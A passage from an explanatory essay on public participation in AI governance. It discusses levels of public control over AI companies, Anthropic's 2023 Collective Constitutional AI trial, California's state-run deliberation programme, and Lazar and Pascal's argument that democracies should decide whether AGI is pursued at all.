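| 5 | Governs itself | The public also decides when and how such processes take place |

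A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to a badly made decision can be risky, so they also ask whether participants were representative and well informed, whether the process could resist manipulation, and whether the company can legally commit itself. The last condition is hard to meet, because a company that promises level 3 may drop the promise when it becomes expensive, unless a law or contract lets somebody enforce it.

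Anthropic ran one of the best-known trials, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for its own models. The company reported that the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

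The trial showed that public input needn't make a model less capable, but its effect on products was small. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the clauses to train a model that it released. The company didn't have to use any, so this was level 1. The participants were all American, although people elsewhere use the same models. They chose principles for a chatbot's behaviour, which is very different from deciding whether a company should train a more dangerous system, and they had no way to hold the company accountable for what it did with their answers.

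Elected governments can run public deliberations themselves, and voters can punish politicians who ignore the results. California has a state-run deliberation programme, Engaged California, and a new law is meant to make it permanent. It would be a good way to ask residents how much risk they would accept from frontier AI, as long as legislators had to respond publicly to the answer.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask the more basic question of whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In debates over most AI policies, including pacing, people take that goal for granted and argue about how fast to pursue it. Developers are openly trying to build AGI and think they will succeed within two to five years. Lazar and Pascal argue that the public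 has to help shape this effort now or may lose the chance.

Giving up AGI would be harder than giving up biological weapons was for the United States, because governments and investors expect AGI to bring enormous wealth and power. A ban would be at least as tempting to break as the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union violated, so it would need reliable inspections in every country capable of building AGI. Pacing AGI development needs the same inspections, which is a good reason to work on them before voters decide whether AGI should exist.
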